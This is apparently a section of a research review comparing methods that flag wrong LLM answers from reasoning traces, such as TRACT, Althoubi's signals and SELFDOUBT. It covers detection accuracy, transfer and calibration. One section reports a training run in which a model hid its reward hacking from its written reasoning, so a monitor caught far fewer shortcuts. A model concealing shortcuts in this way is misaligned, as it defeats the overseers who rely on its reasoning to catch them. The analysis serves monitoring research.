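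| Llama-3-70B | 0.754 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.646 |
| Nova Pro | 0.784 | 0.568 | 0.446 | 0.565 | 0.591 |
| Average | 0.789 | 0.707 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.696 |

TRACT works fairly well on MATH-500 for all five models, but its performance on the other benchmarks depends heavily on the model. The highest and lowest values in the table both come from object tracking, the BIG-Bench Hard task in which people swap objects.

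One possible reason is that MATH-500 covers five levels of difficulty, while the object-tracking problems all have the same form. A score that mostly reflects difficulty would be less informative on the object-tracking problems. Nemotron's 0.841 doesn't fit this explanation, but the token limit may have cut off many of its responses, and truncated traces are easy to recognise.

Nova Pro's 0.446 isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The paper doesn't report how many questions each model got wrong. If Nova Pro missed 50 of 250, the 95% interval would be about 0.36 to 0.53. The causal questions come from only one of CausalT5K's ten domains. (The main text calls it D6, which covers environment and climate, but the tables label it D4.)

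Other studies tested simpler signals on some of the same combinations:

- For Gemma-3-27B on MATH-500, Althoubi got an AUROC of 0.929 from length alone, compared with TRACT's 0.830. Gemma's responses averaged 771 tokens there, so TRACT's token limit probably affected few of them.
- For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, *SELFDOUBT* reports 0.813 for its hedge-to-verify ratio, 0.835 for stated confidence and 0.761 for length. Each of these needs only one trace. TRACT reached 0.808 with ten.
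- For Gemma-3-27B on GPQA-Diamond, TRACT's 0.754 is higher than the 0.668 that Althoubi got from agreement among eight samples.

The studies used different prompts and sampling settings, and TRACT's labels apply to questions while Althoubi's apply to single samples. Small gaps between their results therefore mean little, but length scores 0.1 higher on the benchmark where TRACT does best, which makes the missing length-only baseline a more serious problem.

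### What each block contributes

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested TRACT's three blocks of features separately, averaging the results over the five models. The content block, which compares wording across samples and counts repeated names, scored 0.803 on MATH-500 and 0.675 on GPQA-Diamond. The structure block, which measures hedging and step lengths, scored highest of the three on the causal questions, at 0.663.

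The results on GPQA-Diamond, where the full score averages 0.707, support the paper's conclusion that the three blocks complement each other. On MATH-500 and the causal questions, one block alone did slightly better than the full score, which averages 0.789 and 0.650 respectively. The full score still has an advantage, because nobody knows in advance which block will suit a new benchmark.

The content block may succeed on mathematics because it detects disagreement about the answer. TRACT deletes the answer lines, but one of the block's features compares the last steps that remain, which in mathematics solutions may well contain the answer in another form.

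The paper's edits give some support to this explanation. On MATH-500, TRACT's average AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.717 under FORCE and 0.738 under REMOVE. On object tracking and the causal questions, neither edit changed it. But the paper doesn't report how each block performed after the edits.

### Combining TRACT with another detector

According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, combining TRACT with another detector raises its average AUROC by 5 to 20 points (a point is 0.01). They fitted a logistic regression to TRACT and one other detector at a time on three quarters of the questions, then used it to score the remaining quarter. They repeated this until every question had a combined score.

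The averages in the paper match the result of picking the best of seven partners separately for each benchmark. For gpt-oss-120b, for example, the reported average of 0.841 combines results from three partners: RACE on MATH-500, semantic entropy on object tracking, and semantic embedding uncertainty on the other two benchmarks. A user couldn't make these choices without already knowing which answers were wrong. The last column gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same partner on every benchmark. That partner is exact repetition of answers, which is close to a plain measure of agreement.

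| Model | Gain with the best partner for each benchmark | Gain with answer repetition throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Nemotron-30B | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4 | 2.8 |

The gains remain substantial. Adding answer repetition to TRACT improved on TRACT alone in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Other measures paired with TRACT helped much less reliably. Across all 140 combinations of model, benchmark and paired measure, the AUROC rose in 95 and fell in 44.

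The worst results came from Nova Pro on object tracking, where three partners lowered the AUROC from 0.446 to between 0.201 and 0.274. Values this far below 0.5 mean the fitted score ranked answers backwards. This can happen when a benchmark has very few wrong answers, because a pattern learned from some of them may be reversed in the rest.

Even the real gains don't show that TRACT adds anything to the method it is combined with, because the paper's headline figures measure only the improvement over TRACT alone. If answer repetition alone had an AUROC of 0.79 for Nova Pro and TRACT contributed nothing, the combination would still beat TRACT's 0.591 by about 20 points. The paper does use bold type to mark the combinations that beat both of their component methods.

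The regression also learned from correct labels for the same model and benchmark, an advantage that TRACT alone didn't have. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a combination would work on a new benchmark.

### What changes on a new benchmark

Althoubi ran such a test, fitting on MATH-500 and evaluating on the other four benchmarks. The table shows how the AUROC of four single signals differed between MATH-500 and the other benchmarks taken together. The averages over the eight models are calculated from Althoubi's figures.

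| Signal | Average change | Range over eight models | Models with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.140 | −0.220 to −0.079 | 8 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.104 | −0.167 to +0.007 | 7 |
| Probe of activations | −0.042 | −0.211 to +0.152 | 6 |
| Log-probability of the text | +0.061 | −0.013 to +0.146 | 1 |

Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study. Length had the largest average loss, but the average loss for agreement was nearly as large. For two of the eight models, the loss was slightly larger for agreement than for length.

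Length also has no weights to fit, so its drop on other benchmarks can't come from weights fitted poorly to MATH-500. It drops because it separates right answers from wrong ones unusually well on MATH-500. Length works better on open-ended mathematics than on multiple choice, so the drop from one mathematics benchmark to another may be much smaller than these averages suggest.

Althoubi's combination of six signals did no better, on average, than agreement alone on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it. Its AUROC was on average 0.0118 higher across all five benchmarks, but the average difference on the four not used for fitting was −0.0003.

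On the new benchmarks, the combination helped three of the four reasoning models, by 0.014 to 0.030, and hurt the other four models, by 0.002 to 0.039. Other signals may add more when a model reasons because agreement is then a weaker sign, as it was for Qwen3 with reasoning on. But with only eight models, this difference could easily be chance.

### The guessing ceiling

Lucky guesses account for some of the loss in AUROC on multiple-choice benchmarks. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, they limited the best possible AUROC to 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605.

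Althoubi derives this ceiling by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it would order lucky and unlucky guesses correctly only half the time. With $a$ for accuracy, $c$ for the chance rate and $K$ for the share of questions that the model knows, Gemma's ceiling is

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}\approx0.47+\frac{0.53}{2}\approx0.735.$$

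The ceiling explains only part of Gemma's low result. Guessing scores 0.5, and agreement scored 0.105 above that out of a possible 0.235, or 45%. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, agreement scored 0.735 on the same benchmark against a ceiling of 0.838, which is about 70% of the possible gain over guessing. Agreement was a weaker signal for Gemma even after allowing for luck.

The ceiling hardly matters on MMLU-Pro. It was between 0.980 and 0.992 for all eight models, because the questions have ten options and the models are more accurate. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on still reached only 0.723, so something other than luck must explain the gap between that score and the ceiling.

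None of the 16 AUROCs that Althoubi checked exceeded its ceiling, but the ceiling isn't a strict limit. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling, but misleading options could raise it, because a model that tends to pick them does worse than chance on the questions it doesn't know. The same calculation would give a ceiling of 0.86 if Gemma got only 15% of those questions right, and 1 if it got none right, because there would be no lucky guesses.

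### Moving to another model family

A score fitted on one model can fail on another in two ways. It may rank the answers in the wrong order, or it may rank them correctly but give probabilities that are much too high or too low. Althoubi tested for both by fitting the six-signal combination on one model family and applying it to another. All results come from the four benchmarks not used in the fitting. A calibration error of 0.10 means that the predicted chances of being right were off by ten percentage points on average.

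| Fitted on | Applied to | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.819 | 0.148 |
| Olmo-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.813 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 | Gemma-3 | 0.806 | 0.189 |
| Olmo-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.870 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.837 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3 | Olmo-3 | 0.864 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.843 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | 0.728 | 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | Qwen3 | 0.843 | 0.152 |

When the combination was fitted on one model family and applied to another, the AUROC fell by at most 0.033 in five of the six cases. This stability isn't surprising, because agreement had the largest weight in every model and means much the same thing in all of them. Calibration was less dependable. On Olmo-3, the combination fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated as Olmo-3's own, but the one fitted on Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343, meaning its predicted probabilities were off by about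 34 percentage points on average.

Response length may explain both bad results for the combination fitted on Gemma-3. The two Gemma models averaged 824 and 877 tokens per response, and the two Olmo models averaged 7,589 and 9,435. If the combination kept Gemma's scale for length, almost every Olmo trace would count as unusually long. This would lower all the predicted probabilities without changing their order much.

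The Qwen3 group contains each model with reasoning on and off. The same mistake would penalise the long traces from the more accurate setting and so disturb the order in this group. This fits the low AUROC of 0.728. Althoubi doesn't test this explanation, but rescaling length for each model would be an easy way to check it.

The distinction matters because most uses of a warning score need a threshold. If a system accepts answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, an error of 34 points could make it reject most good answers or accept many bad ones, even if the ranking is nearly perfect. *SELFDOUBT* deals with this by calculating the average and spread of its two components from 90 traces of each new model. These traces need no labels, and using them instead of the evaluation data hardly changed how well the score selected answers. But the 90 traces came from the same three benchmarks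 as the evaluation data, so this doesn't show that a threshold would still work for a different kind of question.

The method also requires collecting traces, and the number needed differed between models. Fifteen were enough for Qwen3 4B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method found no usable word list with 15 traces, and results levelled off only at around 60.

### Signals that change direction

Refitting a threshold doesn't help if a signal reverses direction. In Althoubi's six-signal combination, the probability of the answer tokens had a weight of +0.129 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both settings (−0.080 off and −0.379 on), so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model.

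Even that claim needs care, because these are weights in a combination that also includes agreement. Each weight comes from a single fit with no estimate of its uncertainty. The shift from +0.129 to −0.176 is also small compared with the change in the weight on agreement, which fell from 1.943 with reasoning off to 1.018 with it on.

Althoubi's results for token entropy are clearer evidence because they concern one signal on its own. Entropy here measures how unsure the model was about the tokens of its answer. On MATH-500, answers with lower entropy were more likely to be right for all four Qwen3 settings (AUROC 0.586 to 0.618) but less likely to be right for all four Gemma-3 and Olmo-3 models (0.389 to 0.478).

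The direction also varied between benchmarks for the same model. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, although both contain competition mathematics. About a third of the wrong traces on AIME contained no answer the grader could find, which may explain part of the difference.

Disagreement between sampled answers was much more stable. For each of the eight models, its AUROC averaged between 0.828 and 0.879 across the five benchmarks, and it was at least 0.599 on every benchmark.

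These reversals affect scores that need token probabilities, but text features can reverse too. Checking was a good sign in Claude 3.7's mathematics traces and a bad one in those of most other models, and the words that signal errors differed between models with different training. If one of TRACT's features reverses for a new model, its fixed sign will lower the score's AUROC, and someone without labelled answers won't be able to tell.

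### Summaries in place of traces

A further obstacle is that the providers of many newer models release only a summary of the reasoning, as with three of the seven models in *SELFDOUBT*.

A summary can keep much of the useful signal in a full trace. The hedge-to-verify ratio did slightly worse on summaries than on full traces, averaging 0.729 against 0.767, but Gemini accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the average for summaries is 0.762. The full score, which adds stated confidence, averages 0.823 on the summaries from Claude and Grok and 0.798 on full traces.

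On BIG-Bench Hard, Gemini's ratio reached only 0.645, while the length of the summary alone reached 0.827. The full score's AUROC on BIG-Bench Hard fell by almost 12 points when Gemini's word lists were built from a different benchmark.

Summaries also contained fewer hedges. About 35% had none, compared with 18% of full traces. In both groups, the answer was right for 96% of the texts without hedges. These equal rates may not mean that summaries are as trustworthy as full traces, because the summaries came from Claude and Grok, which may be more accurate than the open models that produced the full traces. A better test would have another model summarise an open model's full traces and then score both versions. This would measure how much information the summaries lose while keeping the answering model and its answers the same.

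Summaries could cause more trouble for TRACT, which wasn't designed for them. The summariser sets where paragraphs begin and how long they are, so features based on steps would partly reflect its style. It may also use similar phrases for every sample, which would hide differences between the underlying traces. If a provider changed the summariser but not the model, the scores would shift even though the answers were no better or worse.

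### Training that changes what traces say

Full traces can also become less informative if training rewards a model for how its reasoning reads. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example about reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

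Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process put pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

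A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number missed would have roughly quadrupled.

Warning scores could lose their value in the same way, but this run doesn't show that they already have. It concerned shortcuts and the vocabulary of hacking rather than honest mistakes and hedges. A developer who penalised long or hesitant reasoning, perhaps just to make it cheaper or easier to read, could teach a model to write fewer words and hedges without making its answers more accurate. *SELFDOUBT* lists this as a risk for its own score and reports no test of it.

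Prompts might have a similar effect. If a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when asked, a request to sound decisive could remove the hedges without fixing the error. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. Researchers didn't know this when it came out, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet.

Encouragingly, the AUROC of the *SELFDOUBT* score on full traces also rose with model size, from 0.775 for Qwen3 4B to 0.841 for gpt-oss-120b. This trend is based on four models from two families, all trained before the study, so it can't show how the score would respond to a change in training.

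### Open-ended tasks and agents

All the TRACT results above come from the researchers who designed the score, and they tested it only on questions with a set answer. They say that open-ended writing and tool use would need different tests. Althoubi's questions also have answers that a program can check, and *SELFDOUBT* lists free-form questions, code and mathematics with step-by-step scoring as untested.

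Several of the signs would be hard to interpret on tasks such as essay writing. Ten good essays on the same subject may share little vocabulary, so TRACT's divergence features would give false warnings. FORCE needs a single true answer to insert, and an essay has none. A score based on agreement would need a way to decide which differences matter.

An agent is a model that works through a task by running programs or searching for information. The length of its trace depends partly on what the tools return, and abandoned attempts may be part of doing the job well. If a program fails its tests, an agent that tries another approach is behaving better than one that carries on, though its trace will look more like wandering. A fair evaluation would compare successful and failed runs of the same task and adjust for the number of tool calls. It would also have to count harmful steps as errors, since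 an agent can delete the wrong file and still finish with the right result.
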